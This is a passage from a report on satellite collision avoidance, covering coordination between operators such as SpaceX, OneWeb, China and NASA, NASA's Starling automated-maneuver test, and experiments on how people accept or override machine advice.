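But if OneWeb accepted the offer, its satellite's safety would depend on a late maneuver by another company. In the Aeolus case, a paging bug had kept warnings from SpaceX's on-call operator, and after a similar failure OneWeb might have found out too late to respond. Doing its own burn had little downside by comparison, especially if it helped the satellite climb. OneWeb's decision was reasonable given what it knew, even though a joint plan in which SpaceX moved last would have been more efficient.

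### The Chinese space station

China faced the same problem twice in 2021 and had no working communication channel to SpaceX. China reported in a note, circulated by the United Nations (2021) that December, that its space station had maneuvered on July 1 and October 21 to avoid Starlink satellites. SpaceNews reported that crews were aboard both times.

Starlink-1095 had descended from about 555 kilometers to 382 before the July encounter. The station maneuvered about three and a half hours before the predicted pass. According to The Space Review, Jonathan McDowell, an astrophysicist who tracks satellites, found in public orbit data that the Starlink satellite also seemed to have made a small avoidance burn at around the same time. If he is right, both sides maneuvered without communicating, which is what OneWeb had wanted to prevent.

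In October, Starlink-2305 was climbing through the station's altitude. China said it could not assess the error in the satellite's predicted orbit because the satellite was maneuvering continuously and China did not know its strategy. The station moved almost 19 hours before the close approach, and the Starlink satellite did not appear to respond. McDowell's estimates of how close they would have come range from within one kilometer to within three. China's reason for moving was much like OneWeb's, but China could not ask SpaceX to keep its satellite from maneuvering.

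The United States replied in the United Nations' *Note verbale dated 28 January 2022* (2022) that its military had not estimated a significant probability of collision in either case. According to the note, as quoted by Breaking Defense (2022), the United States would otherwise have notified China's designated contact directly. It also said it knew of no attempt by China to contact it. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that officials had emailed the US side several times and received no reply. Bill Gerstenmaier of SpaceX had said in November 2021 that the company gave the State Department information on close approaches, but "I don't know what happens after."

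The claims about the emails are hard to reconcile, but the claims about risk can be reconciled in several ways. Silverstein suggests that China may accept less risk, or that the two countries' sensors or calculations may differ. Using different measures of risk could also be enough to explain the gap. For the International Space Station, NASA watches for objects entering a box about 4 kilometers deep and 50 kilometers on each side, and a pass within three kilometers could easily fall inside it. The same pass could have a low Pc, either because good data ruled out a collision or because an unpredictable satellite made the uncertainty very large. The US note did not include the Pc values needed to distinguish these explanations.

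China began publishing the station's orbit daily in February 2022. This helps others predict where the station will be, but it does not settle who should move.

Newly launched satellites remain a weak point. After SpaceX complained in December 2025 about a satellite from a Chinese rocket, McDowell called the launch company's response reasonable, according to Slashdot's *SpaceX Alleges a Chinese-Deployed Satellite Risked Colliding with Starlink* (2025). The encounter came two days after launch, which he said was later than launch predictions usually cover. According to SpaceX, one day to several weeks pass between the end of launch screening and a new satellite's first routine screening.

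### Agreeing in advance who moves

About two weeks before the OneWeb encounter, NASA announced an agreement with SpaceX that assigns the roles in advance. Starlink satellites maneuver to avoid NASA's spacecraft, either automatically or on human command. NASA keeps its spacecraft on course unless SpaceX tells it otherwise, so that the two spacecraft do not "inadvertently maneuver into one another." This sets the outcome to the one in the top right corner of the table above.

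Under this agreement, nobody has to negotiate at night, and the side that can act later moves. If NASA hears nothing, the Starlink satellite is responsible, whereas in the Aeolus case silence had no clear meaning. This rule is dangerous only if the satellite cannot move and the message saying so does not arrive. John Janka of Viasat, a competitor of SpaceX, compared relying on the system after a satellite failure to driving on a motorway when the brakes fail. According to the FCC, 20 of 1,383 Starlink satellites, excluding prototypes, had lost the ability to maneuver above their launch orbits by April 2021.

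Two other companies, Kepler and Spire, wanted the FCC to impose a similar arrangement, with SpaceX responsible for avoidance either in general or while its satellites were climbing and descending. The FCC refused in its April 27 order because such a condition "might suggest an absence of responsibility for other operators." Five companies had also complained that they knew too little about SpaceX's software, and the FCC told operators to resolve such questions through good-faith coordination. Shared responsibility keeps a second operator alert in case the first one fails, but it may also lead both to move their satellites.

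SpaceX later divided responsibility by time, a practice that Goldman (2026), in *SpaceX Gen 1 and Gen 2 Semi-Annual Reports*, calls "time-domain deconfliction." The satellite passing through acts early and Starlink acts late, including when the first maneuver was insufficient.

Under such an agreement, OneWeb could have made its burn in April 2021 without asking SpaceX to turn off its automated system. The Starlink satellite would have stayed on its path until the handover, then checked OneWeb's new path and maneuvered only if a collision risk remained. This arrangement gives the slower operator enough time to act while letting the faster one use the newest data.

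The second chance to act can reduce the risk of a collision. If each side failed once in 100 cases, and the failures were unrelated, both would fail in the same case once in 10,000. The benefit would be smaller if the failures had a common cause. For example, if the other operator publishes a wrong ephemeris after its burn, it may believe that the danger is over, and Starlink's software may not start a maneuver. The new ephemeris also has to pass through screening and reach the Starlink satellite before the handover, or the software will react to the other satellite's old path.

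Goldman reports that other satellites maneuvered for Starlink fewer than 20 times outside such agreements in the six months to May 2026. Starlink satellites made more than 207,000 avoidance maneuvers in the same period, including those to avoid debris. SpaceX's much lower threshold for maneuvering explains part of the imbalance. SpaceX also says it takes responsibility for moving in high-risk cases when it cannot reach the other operator.

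The figure of 20 probably understates how often other operators maneuver. It leaves out maneuvers under the time-based agreements, which SpaceX says are hard to count because the operators don't have to contact each other each time. SpaceX may also be unaware of maneuvers by operators who share neither their plans nor their contact details. Those maneuvers are the riskiest, because a Starlink satellite that moves by default is safe only if the other satellite stays where SpaceX expects it to be.

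Dividing responsibility by time works best when one satellite is passing through and the other is staying in its operating orbit. When two constellations share an altitude and each uses software designed to wait for the latest data, their orbits don't determine which should act first. They would need a fixed rule or software that can negotiate, an approach NASA tried in its Starling test.

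## NASA's Starling test of coordination between two operators' satellites

Starling is a group of four small NASA satellites that can plan some of their own maneuvers. They launched in July 2023 into an orbit close to Starlink's, so two nearby fleets could both change course at short notice. In a mission extension called Starling 1.5, NASA and SpaceX tested whether computers could decide which satellite should move. NASA has reported one successful avoidance maneuver, but its accounts of the test don't include response times or a failure rate.

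### Two fleets that both decide late

Under NASA's 2021 agreement with SpaceX, Starlink satellites move to avoid NASA's satellites. This arrangement depends on NASA's satellites being predictable. Hejduk and colleagues explain that NASA publishes every planned maneuver at least 24 hours ahead and then keeps to the plan. An automated satellite would lose much of its advantage under that rule because it can act on shorter notice. Starlink satellites in their service orbits usually fire their thrusters within about five hours of choosing a plan, and those climbing or descending do so within about an hour.

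Even if one fleet were responsible for all avoidance, the other fleet's satellite might plan a routine burn to hold its position while the first was planning to avoid it, and the two burns could put them on a collision course.

Faster screening makes such conflicts much less likely. Suppose each operator submits a plan at a random moment in the same 12-hour period. If screening results take eight hours, the second operator has an 89 percent chance of submitting its plan before learning of the first. If results take one minute, the chance is about 1 in 360.

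Starling's rocket was originally going to release it at 550 kilometers, in the middle of the Starlink constellation, but NASA negotiated a somewhat higher orbit. Starling still had conjunctions with one layer of Starlink satellites, though typically with a probability of collision (Pc) too low to require a maneuver. This made it a convenient test case, because the team could practice on approaches that posed little danger.

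### How the exchange works

In a design published in 2023, Hejduk and colleagues replace calls and emails with a shared computer on the ground, the screening node, which stores the latest ephemeris for every participating satellite.

1. The satellite's software predicts its path, compares it with the conjunction data messages (CDMs) on board and plans a maneuver if one is needed.
2. The operator's ground system turns the plan into an ephemeris and submits it to the node.
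3. The node compares this ephemeris with all the others and sends new CDMs, with a target of less than one minute for the whole step.
4. If a conjunction exceeds either operator's maneuver threshold, the node lists it on a shared board.
5. One operator claims responsibility and submits a new path that removes the risk without creating another serious conjunction.
6. Once the node has cleared the new path, the satellite carries out the burn.

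An operator can submit a path with one of three levels of commitment. A "candidate" path lets the operator explore an idea, and only that operator sees the results. A "definitive" path replaces the old one in the database even if it creates a dangerous conjunction. A "candidate-definitive" path replaces the old one only if the screening finds no risk above a limit the operator has chosen. Operators can also submit a ranked list of paths, and the node accepts the first one that passes.

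The one-minute target matters for satellites with brief ground contacts. Newman and Hejduk (2024), in *Automating Maneuvers*, want the satellite to send down its plan, have it screened and receive the results during a single contact. If screening takes too long, the satellite has to wait for the next contact.

The other operator does not approve or reject the proposed burn. Each operator only indicates whether it will take responsibility for the conjunction.

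| Status | Meaning | What the other operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | neither operator has taken a position | claim the conjunction if time is running out |
| Claimed | one operator will move and will soon submit a new path | stay on its published path |
| Refused | one operator will not move | move its own satellite, if it can |

An operator may refuse to maneuver because its satellite has no working thruster, the conjunction appeared too late for a safe maneuver, or Pc is below the operator's threshold.

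If no answer comes, the status remains "none," so the other operator knows that nobody has promised to move and can take responsibility for moving. This would have made ESA's position clearer in the Aeolus case, when SpaceX stopped responding. Under a fixed rule, by contrast, an operator might wait for a satellite to move when its controllers had never received the warning.

The commercial service Satcat handles a lack of communication from an operator differently. Its *Rules of the Road* assigns responsibility according to how well each satellite can maneuver, and lets operators override the assignment. According to Satcat's *Operator Coordination*, the service lists a satellite with automatic avoidance as "assumed to mitigate." This makes a message unnecessary when the software is working. But if someone has switched the software off, as SpaceX did for OneWeb in 2021, the assumption could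 result in neither satellite maneuvering.

### What a claim cannot guarantee

A voluntary system can still end with neither satellite maneuvering, because both operators may refuse or wait too long. Hejduk and colleagues expect an operator's status to change to "refused" if its ground station fails, but an operator that has lost its connection may be unable to send the refusal. The board would then still show "none," and the other operator would have to act on that status.

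An operator can also avoid work by waiting. If one operator must commit 24 hours before the time of closest approach (TCA) and the other only 12 hours before, the faster operator can leave every maneuver to the slower one. Hejduk and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it to licensing authorities to set fair rules. The board's record would at least show who had moved and who had refused.

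The designers first considered a stricter system, in which the node would reject any path that created a serious conjunction. Whoever submitted the next update would then have to move, even if that update contained no maneuver and only corrected for changing drag. If one operator updates its ephemeris hourly and another daily, the hourly operator has about a 98 percent chance of submitting the next update after a new conjunction arises between their satellites, and so of having to move. The rule would penalize operators for frequent updates, which improve everyone's predictions.

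A claim also does not guarantee that the burn will work. The board grays out a conjunction once the new path passes screening, even though the satellite may not have reached that path yet. If the thruster then fails, the node keeps using the planned path until it receives a corrected ephemeris.

### What NASA has reported

The test was due to begin in January 2024, but one Starling satellite needed frequent software restarts, which delayed the test by about five months. In 2023, NASA intended to adapt Freddie, its system for keeping drones apart, as the screening node. By 2024, SpaceX had developed the node instead, and it later ran the screening service.

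In March 2025, NASA announced that Starling had accepted responsibility for a conjunction with a Starlink satellite, then planned and carried out the maneuver by itself. The table compares that announcement with the plan.

| | Plan in 2024 | Result in NASA's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Test period | May 20 to December 31, 2024 | no dates |
| Encounters | as many as the experiment needed | one maneuver, no total |
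| Screening time | under one minute | no figure |
| Serious conjunctions identified on board | nearly all | no figure |
| Serious conjunctions with a planned maneuver | nearly all | no figure |
| Failures and human interventions | no target | no figure |

One success is weak evidence of reliability, since a system that fails half the time has an even chance of passing a single test. The test also left most of the protocol untried. Starling took responsibility for maneuvering, although SpaceX usually does so when another operator shares its plans. NASA reports no case in which an operator refused, failed to answer or lost its connection.

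It is also unclear whether the conjunction was real. The 2025 announcement describes the maneuver as "resolving a close approach with a Starlink satellite." NASA's mission page, revised in March 2026, calls the event a "conjunction simulation test." According to both accounts, the satellite performed a maneuver, so at least the maneuver took place in orbit. The conjunction may have existed only in the data, or it may have been a real but harmless approach that the team treated as dangerous.

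The second explanation would fit the original plan. The team intended to set the maneuver threshold far below the usual range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 so that Starling would have more conjunctions to practice on. People would monitor the automated system and could stop it with kill switches. They would handle any conjunction above the usual thresholds by hand, outside the experiment. This precaution was sensible, but it meant that even complete results would not show how the software handled a dangerous conjunction.

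The targets require the software to find "nearly all" conjunctions, rather than all of them. Newman and Hejduk argue that a miss is acceptable because conjunctions usually appear seven days ahead, which gives the software several chances to find them. If each check independently missed 10 percent of conjunctions, all three of three checks would miss only 1 in 1,000. But if the software missed a conjunction because an object's covariance was wrong, it could miss it again at every check.

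### From experiment to service

SpaceX now offers the screening part to other operators free of charge. According to Starlink, more than a dozen had joined a closed trial before SpaceX began adding data from its Stargaze tracking system. Starlink's *Space Safety Platform Documentation* gives a typical screening time of less than a minute, while its *API Patterns* gives "a minute or two." Both are the company's figures for its own service, not measurements from the Starling test.

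New operators start in a separate test version, where mistakes cannot affect real maneuvers. Starlink's *Quick-Start Guide* describes two kinds of submission, "definitive" and "hypothetical," but not the conditional option in the 2023 design. It also advises operators to list an email address and a phone number for coordination, so fast screening has not eliminated the calls.

Another drawback is that SpaceX runs both the service and one of the fleets it screens. Newman and Hejduk suggested that a node could be located in a neutral country, or that the US Department of Commerce could take over the function. The department's traffic service added on-demand screening for its trial users in May 2025, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Implements Program Increment 1.2* (2025).

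### Planning on board without acting

Another NASA software package, autoNGC, flew on Starling in 2025 with less authority. *Flight Test of the autonomous Navigation, Guidance, and Control (autoNGC) Software* (2026) reports that the software met all three of its goals, which were to work out the satellite's position from GPS, predict its path and covariance for three days, and compute maneuvers to hold its orbit.

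Those are most of the inputs an avoidance system needs about its own satellite. But the goals did not include carrying out burns or judging whether a conjunction was risky enough to justify one. autoNGC also needed outside information about other objects. A separate Starling experiment, FALCON, combines the satellites' cameras with an on-board catalog of thousands of known objects, according to *NASA satellites ace world's 1st 'lost-in-space' GPS-free navigation experiment*. Such observations might eventually make on-board avoidance less dependent on data from the ground.

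### How software earns permission to act

*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a "trust gap" in which operators do not trust new software enough to test it in space but cannot come to trust it without those tests. The framework adds real equipment step by step and sets criteria for moving to the next stage.

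| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | only the software | bad decisions in thousands of varied cases |
| Processor-in-the-loop | the flight computer | calculations that take too long |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | also sensors, actuators and control boards | faulty connections and unexpected responses |
| Robotic emulation | moving models in a laboratory | sensitivity to real noise and delays |
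| Flight | the satellite in orbit | conditions that the ground tests left out |

Hobbs and colleagues want each stage to run in a closed loop, where the software's action changes the data it receives next. Traditional tests often use recorded data, which stay the same whatever the software does. Validating maneuver advice by replaying old CDMs has the same weakness.

The team's case study is a neural network that turns a satellite to point in a chosen direction. Developers often start with this task because a mistake, such as pointing the solar panels or antenna the wrong way, is usually manageable, whereas a wrong avoidance burn can cause a collision. The team had not yet added deliberate faults to its hardware tests, which would be especially important for a system that has to recognize a failed thruster.

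Collision avoidance would also need a different test environment. Robotic models are useful when satellites operate close together, but an avoidance decision usually comes hours before the objects meet. A simulator that sends some CDMs late, omits others and includes contradictory ones would probably reveal more. It should include a second operator that sometimes refuses responsibility for a conjunction, fails to answer, or changes course after claiming responsibility.

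The framework's list goes from ground tests to flight, but avoidance software needs two more stages before it can act alone. First, human-in-the-loop tests would check whether analysts supervising the software during simulated failures notice a bad plan in time to stop it. Then, in advisory mode, the satellite would plan burns in orbit without carrying them out, and analysts would compare its plans with their own.

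Starling followed part of this path. Miller (2024) describes ROMEO, an experiment in which the satellites were to plan and execute their own burns. At the end of the primary mission, NASA reported that the software had successfully planned an orbit change but had not yet shown it could carry one out. The avoidance test came afterward, using low-risk conjunctions while people monitored it. If the test succeeded, Newman and Hejduk wanted the on-board software to pass a safety certification before other NASA missions used it.

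Four satellites cannot supply much statistical evidence. Showing that the software misses fewer than 1 in 100 cases would take about 300 straight successes. If each satellite needed avoidance burns as often as a second-generation Starlink satellite does now, about 46 times a year, the four would produce only about 140 cases in nine months. Operators of larger fleets could provide this evidence faster if they were willing to publish their failures as well as their successes.

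### Supervision by preset limits

When there is no time to approve each maneuver, people can decide beforehand what the software may do. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy* (2025) describes this arrangement in STARS, a US Air Force Research Laboratory program that led to the flight test in the Hobbs study. Before a mission, developers train several neural networks to behave in different ways, and the operator selects one. The operator also sets safety limits and mission constraints.

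A separate program, called runtime assurance, enforces those limits. It checks each action the network proposes and can substitute a safe one. If the result is still unacceptable, the operator can send scripted commands that override the network. Hobbs and colleagues add a "watchdog," which monitors activity inside the neural network for signs that its performance is about to decline.

An avoidance system's limits might include a maximum burn, a permitted altitude range and a maximum Pc for the new path. These limits can stop the software from emptying the fuel tank in one burn or sending the satellite to a forbidden altitude, but they are less useful against four other kinds of failure.

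- **Wrong data.** If a covariance is too small, a dangerous path can have a low calculated Pc. A limit on Pc would accept that path because it relies on the same wrong covariance.
- **Failure to act.** A limit on burns does nothing if the software overlooks a conjunction and never proposes one. Catching that would take a second check for conjunctions, preferably with independent data.
- **Repeated small errors.** Software that replans every ten minutes could obey a limit of 1 centimeter per second per burn and still use 1.44 meters per second in a day. A daily limit would stop this, but only if someone had thought to set one.
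- **Conflicts with other satellites.** Two burns can each stay within their limits and still put the satellites on a collision course, which is why Starling and Starlink needed a shared screening node.

An override provides some protection in these cases if a person notices the problem while the satellite is in contact and there is still time to plan a replacement maneuver. There may be no chance to do this if the satellite fires its thrusters within an hour of finalizing its plan. Stopping the software can also be the wrong response, because a satellite that needed to move will then stay on its original path.

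## Experiments on people who accept or reject machine advice

An approval step or a kill switch protects a satellite only if the person using it can tell good advice from bad. No published experiment appears to have had conjunction analysts accept or override machine-proposed maneuvers. The six analysts in the study by Ravi and colleagues judged their 30 conjunctions without any recommendation. Ferrara and colleagues note that, outside fleets such as Starlink, people still decide whether to maneuver. Most of these operators would next adopt a system in which a machine proposes maneuvers and a person accepts or overrides them, so experiments on that arrangement are needed.

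Participants would be hard to find, because the five organizations in Ravi's survey employed two to seven analysts each, or 10 to 35 in total. Researchers would also have to simulate the conjunctions to know the correct answers.

The available evidence comes from related tasks. The closest is a simulated decision about a Mars landing, in which participants weighed technical data without a time limit, but they were novices. Experiments in air traffic control had professionals accept or reject proposed maneuvers, but gave them only 15 seconds. Interviews with telescope operators and a test of a satellite control interface are less relevant because nobody in them had to judge a machine's decision.

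### A Mars landing with an unreliable adviser

In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) asked people recruited online to act as the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decide whether to land a probe along a proposed trajectory or abort. The experiment had two rounds with 90 participants each. The first 90 were 70 women and 20 men aged 18 to 65, according to Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh's *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*.

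Each landing followed the same steps:

1. Two-thirds of the participants saw the conditions at Mars, meaning the positions of navigation satellites, the dust storms and the entry angle, and judged whether they were safe. Half of these people also had to answer questions about what they saw.
2. Everyone saw six charts of the trajectory, including speed, heating and confidence in the landing, and chose to land or abort. Half of the participants had to rate each chart before choosing.
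3. The "AI Mission Computer" revealed its own recommendation, and the participant made the final decision.

The combinations produced six groups of about 15 people each. After six practice rounds, each person decided on ten landings. The researchers had set the computer's answers in advance. In the first round, its recommendation was always right. In the second, it was right 60 percent of the time and failed in particular weather, a pattern the participants had to discover for themselves.

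| Agreement with the computer | Conditions hidden | Conditions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Before its advice, computer always right | 60–85% | 80–95% |
| After its advice, computer always right | about 90% | about 90% |
| Before its advice, computer right 60% of the time | 60–75% | 55–70% |

In the first round, the computer's answers were correct, so the higher agreement among participants who saw the conditions meant that their own decisions were better (p = 0.0001). The test statistics imply that seeing the conditions accounted for about a fifth of the variation between participants. Once participants had a reliable adviser, the groups did not differ significantly.

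The second round is more relevant to overrides. The more participants knew about the conditions, the less often they followed a wrong recommendation, and this knowledge explained about a sixth of the variation (p = 0.0006). Even the best-informed participants followed wrong recommendations about 40 percent of the time. Srivastava and colleagues found the effect of knowledge by analyzing the wrong recommendations separately, after finding no significant effect on agreement overall (p = 0.08), so it needs confirmation.

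By a rough calculation, this adviser may have contributed little. If well-informed participants accepted every correct recommendation and 40 percent of the wrong ones, they were right in 84 percent of landings, well above the computer's 60 percent. But in the first round, people with the same information were right 80 to 95 percent of the time before they saw any recommendation. Although these were different people, whose landings may not have been equally difficult, the comparison suggests that a person who checks a poor adviser may do no better than one who works alone.

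The experiment also leaves some doubt about why the information helped. After participants judged the conditions, the computer gave them its own assessment, which was correct in both rounds. The informed groups therefore received extra reliable advice as well as the data.

Situation awareness means knowing what is going on in the task and what it implies. Srivastava and colleagues inferred it from how often the person and the computer independently reached the same decision, and did not measure it directly in every group. This method works when the computer is right, but when the computer is wrong 40 percent of the time, two people can have the same agreement rate even if one is catching its errors and the other is making new ones.

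In the second round, people who saw the conditions reported more effort and mental demand, but their frustration and their rating of their own performance did not change significantly. Rating each chart did not significantly improve decisions in either round, and participants who had to rate the charts tended to find the task more demanding and frustrating.

Showing the conditions had no significant effect on how capable people rated the computer (p = 0.48 in the second round), although it changed how often they followed bad advice. Their general trust in people or technology, measured beforehand, did not predict their decisions either. According to the paper's abstract, the technique accurately calibrated trust, but the evidence for that is in people's decisions, not their ratings. An operator who wants to know whether analysts rely on a tool appropriately should therefore watch what they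 do with its advice instead of using a questionnaire.

Conjunction analysts know their task far better than these participants knew theirs. The analysts' software would also be wrong much less often, perhaps a few times a year, and its errors would not be chosen so that a novice could detect them. Expertise should make errors easier to catch and rarity should make them harder, but the experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger.

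### Explanations when the data are poor

Explaining a machine's advice to people is different from giving them the data. *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* tested explanations in a simulated task in which participants diagnosed spacecraft faults with an AI assistant. Participants did significantly worse on the half of the cases that were uncertain, and the more advanced explanations helped most in those cases.

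If this result holds for conjunctions, a tool should give its fullest explanations when a covariance is large or the probability of collision (Pc) is unstable. Long explanations for the hundreds of clear cases would only add reading. But diagnosing a fault differs from judging a conjunction, because an explanation of a fault can point to a symptom that the person can check. When the debris is poorly tracked, even a perfect explanation can only show that the necessary information is missing.

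Boyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task*, compare several types of explanation in a changing spaceflight simulation. They assess performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference separately. The Mars experiment shows why separate measures are necessary, because the information provided there improved decisions and increased effort but left trust unchanged. An operator who chose a display because analysts liked it could easily choose the wrong one.

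*Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* uses behavior as a measure of trust. Participants worked with a simulated system that searched satellite data for troops and was right either 67 or 84 percent of the time, though participants were not told these figures. They could accept each classification or open a review, which showed three pieces of data and the system's confidence. A satellite operator could track the same behavior by logging how often analysts open the covariance data before they approve a burn. An analyst who opens the data may not understand them, but approving dozens of burns without opening them would be a warning sign.

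### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) studied whether air traffic controllers accept advice more readily when it matches what they would have done. No software could imitate an individual controller exactly, so he used recordings and presented them as machine advice.

Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland, including three trainees, first resolved conflicts between simulated aircraft by changing headings and speeds. About three weeks later they handled the same conflicts with an adviser presented as automated, and had 15 seconds to accept or reject each proposal. Half of the proposals were the controller's own earlier solutions, and the other half came from a colleague who had resolved the conflict in a different but workable way. Westin had rotated the traffic and renamed the entry and exit points, and the controllers said afterward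 that they had not recognized their own solutions.

| Type of proposal or traffic | Accepted | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Own earlier solution | 75.0% | 4.9 seconds |
| Colleague's solution | 56.6% | 5.9 seconds |
| Complex traffic | 74.6% | 5.1 seconds |
| Simple traffic | 57.0% | 5.7 seconds |

Both the origin of the solution (p = 0.005) and the complexity of the traffic (p = 0.004) significantly affected acceptance. Controllers also responded significantly faster to their own solutions, but the effect of traffic complexity on response time was not quite significant.

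The controllers rejected a quarter of their own solutions, which Westin counts as 64 of 256. The percentages are safer to use than the counts, because 16 controllers with 16 proposals each should give a total of 256, not the 512 he reports.

Westin ran a second experiment to test whether controllers were biased against machines. He told five experienced controllers that some proposals came from a colleague and others from software. In questionnaires they slightly preferred the human adviser, but they did not treat the proposals differently in the simulation. Five people are too few to rule out a moderate bias.

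Controllers' inconsistency is a better-supported explanation. Westin found that controllers who resolved the same conflict four times were each consistent about the general approach, such as passing an aircraft in front of another or behind it, but much less consistent about details such as whether to turn left or right and by how many degrees. They also disagreed with one another about the approach.

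Controllers rejected about 43 percent of their colleagues' solutions and 25 percent of their own, although all the proposals were safe. If 25 percent is the normal rejection rate for advice that a person once considered good, unfamiliarity explains less than half of the rejections of colleagues' solutions. A high override rate therefore does not show that the software is bad, and an operator who tuned the software until the overrides stopped might remove good proposals.

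Satellite analysts also disagree among themselves, so they will often receive advice that departs from their habits. But Westin's controllers always had to resolve the conflict, so his results apply mainly to how an analyst would choose between burns. For example, an analyst who prefers late burns may reject a sound early one. It is less clear whether analysts would be equally resistant to a machine's "no-go".

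A tool could gain acceptance by learning each analyst's style. Westin warns that this could increase trust regardless of how reliable the tool is. An analyst who tends to overlook diluted cases would get software that overlooks them too, and would find its advice convincing. Offering several different burns, as AutoCA can, seems safer because analysts can follow their habits and still see the alternatives, but nobody has tested this with conjunctions.

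His method could fill part of the gap in research on analysts. Researchers could change the object names and dates in old conjunctions, reverse the geometry, and present an analyst's earlier decisions as a machine's advice. That would measure how often analysts contradict themselves. Ravi and colleagues suspected that they do, but could not test it. Researchers could also include deliberately wrong recommendations in simulated encounters with known outcomes, to see whether analysts reject those rather than the correct ones.

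### Approval, veto and time pressure

Westin also compared two modes of authority. In approval mode, the software's solution took effect only if the controller accepted it within 15 seconds. In veto mode, it took effect after 15 seconds unless the controller rejected it. He found no difference between the two modes.

The controllers nearly always answered within the time limit, so they rarely experienced the difference between the two modes. For satellites, that difference appears when an analyst is asleep or a message doesn't get through, as happened before the Aeolus maneuver. An experiment with an alert person at the screen cannot test those situations. A useful experiment would need participants away from the console, calls that fail to arrive, and warnings at night.

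The traffic results are the best evidence here on time pressure. Controllers' acceptance rate was 18 percentage points higher in complex traffic than in simple traffic, and they tended to answer faster. Westin suggests they did not fully evaluate the proposals. Several controllers told him that when workload was high, they felt driven by the display and assessed conflicts less thoroughly.

This is consistent with automation bias but does not prove it. Advice is more useful to a busy person, so accepting more of it can be sensible, and the proposals contained no errors for the controllers to miss. The Mars experiment included errors but no time limit, and participants still followed many of the errors. The results suggest that extra time alone will not stop people from accepting bad advice, and that time pressure may make them accept more advice of every kind. Showing how errors and time pressure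 interact would require an experiment that varies both.

Conjunction analysts are rarely as rushed as these controllers, but time pressure can build if several cases arrive together or the last ground contact is approaching. Operators could reduce this pressure by sending the analyst a proposed burn as soon as the software generates it, even if the decision can wait. This suggestion is based on the timing of conjunctions, not on an experiment.

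### Conflicting instructions over Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany after an air traffic controller and an automated system gave the Tupolev's crew opposite instructions. All 71 people on the two planes died. Westin cites the accident as an example of improper reliance on automated aids.

Both aircraft carried a traffic collision avoidance system, known as TCAS. It detects other aircraft through their transponders, and when two equipped aircraft are on a collision course, the systems agree that one will climb and the other will descend. The sequence lasted less than a minute:

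1. A controller in Zurich, working alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend.
2. Seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.
3. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended.
4. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and also descended.
5. The controller, who did not know what TCAS had ordered, repeated his instruction to descend, and the aircraft collided.

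Either instruction to the Tupolev could have made sense by itself. The controller's instruction would have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, but TCAS had already instructed the Boeing to descend. After the accident, the International Civil Aviation Organization clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller contradicts it. The rule works because the other crew can then rely on those pilots to respond as agreed.

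Satellite operators usually have hours to ask the other operator what it intends to do and to check the machine's data. In 2021, OneWeb and SpaceX did almost the opposite of the aviation rule when they switched the software off and left the maneuver to people, which they had time to do safely. A rule that always put the machine first would prevent such decisions and force operators to carry out burns that they knew were based on a faulty covariance.

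Satellites also differ from aircraft in having no shared, certified avoidance system. TCAS units follow a common standard and coordinate opposite maneuvers. In orbit, requiring operators to follow automated advice would be dangerous until the systems could coordinate which satellite moves. NASA and SpaceX attempted this kind of coordination with Starling.

Part of the lesson applies to orbit. Anyone who overrides an automated maneuver needs to know what the software has ordered and what the other operator expects. Stopping a burn can be as dangerous as the Tupolev's descent if the other operator has left its satellite on course because it was promised that the first satellite would move.

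### What to put on the screen

The Mars experiment supports showing people the data behind a recommendation, preferably before they see the recommendation. For a conjunction, useful data would probably include both covariances, the age of the latest tracking, the changes in Pc and miss distance, and the maximum Pc. This list is conjecture, since no experiment has compared conjunction displays in this way.

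People who will work with automation ask for similar information. *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing* (Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with future users of MACHINA, US Space Force software that schedules telescopes to observe satellites and debris. The number of interviewees is eight in the paper's text but seven in its table of participants. Their experience ranged from nine months to 40 years.

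The interviewees wanted to know why the software had chosen a schedule and to see an object's history. One asked for a preview that played the schedule forward, because many observations failed for reasons that users could not see. They also wanted to choose which missed observations should trigger an alert, since most could wait. They said people should set the priorities, because software may lack information about political events or a change in a commander's intentions. One wanted to keep final approval of every schedule.

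These preferences come from a small group, three of whom were helping to develop the software, and they do not show what improves decisions. However, the argument about priorities applies well to conjunction screens too, so these should make it easy to enter what the mission needs that day. Jaunzemis, Feigh and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Systems Engineering Applied to Decision Support in Space Situational Awareness*, went further and tested a sensor-scheduling prototype with operators. Their preliminary results show that the operators could use it to answer decision-makers' questions, but do not show how well the operators would detect bad advice.

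Stronger evidence supports arranging information around the task. Designers at the US company Sonalysts worked with more than 60 Air Force personnel over nearly three years to redesign a satellite control interface. The older screens grouped data by satellite subsystem, such as power or temperature, so operators had to search several windows to complete one job. The new interface grouped the data needed for each maneuver or task, and operators could go from a summary warning to the detailed readings behind it.

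In the test described in *A Case for User-Centered Design in Satellite Command and Control* (2021), twelve active-duty operators used both the old and new interfaces for three kinds of satellite contact of varying complexity. All had experience with the old interface, and half had never flown the simulated satellite. With the new interface, they had significantly better situation awareness and lower workload, and they rated it more usable. Sonalysts' *Adaptable Environment for Space Operations* also reports that operators detected, diagnosed and fixed faults significantly faster and that usability ratings rose by about 30 points.

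This result is more convincing because the operators were familiar with the old interface, although the company that designed the new one also helped run the test. The test concerned how operators control a satellite, not whether they accept advice. A clearer display may help an analyst find a suspicious covariance without making them more willing to contradict the software.

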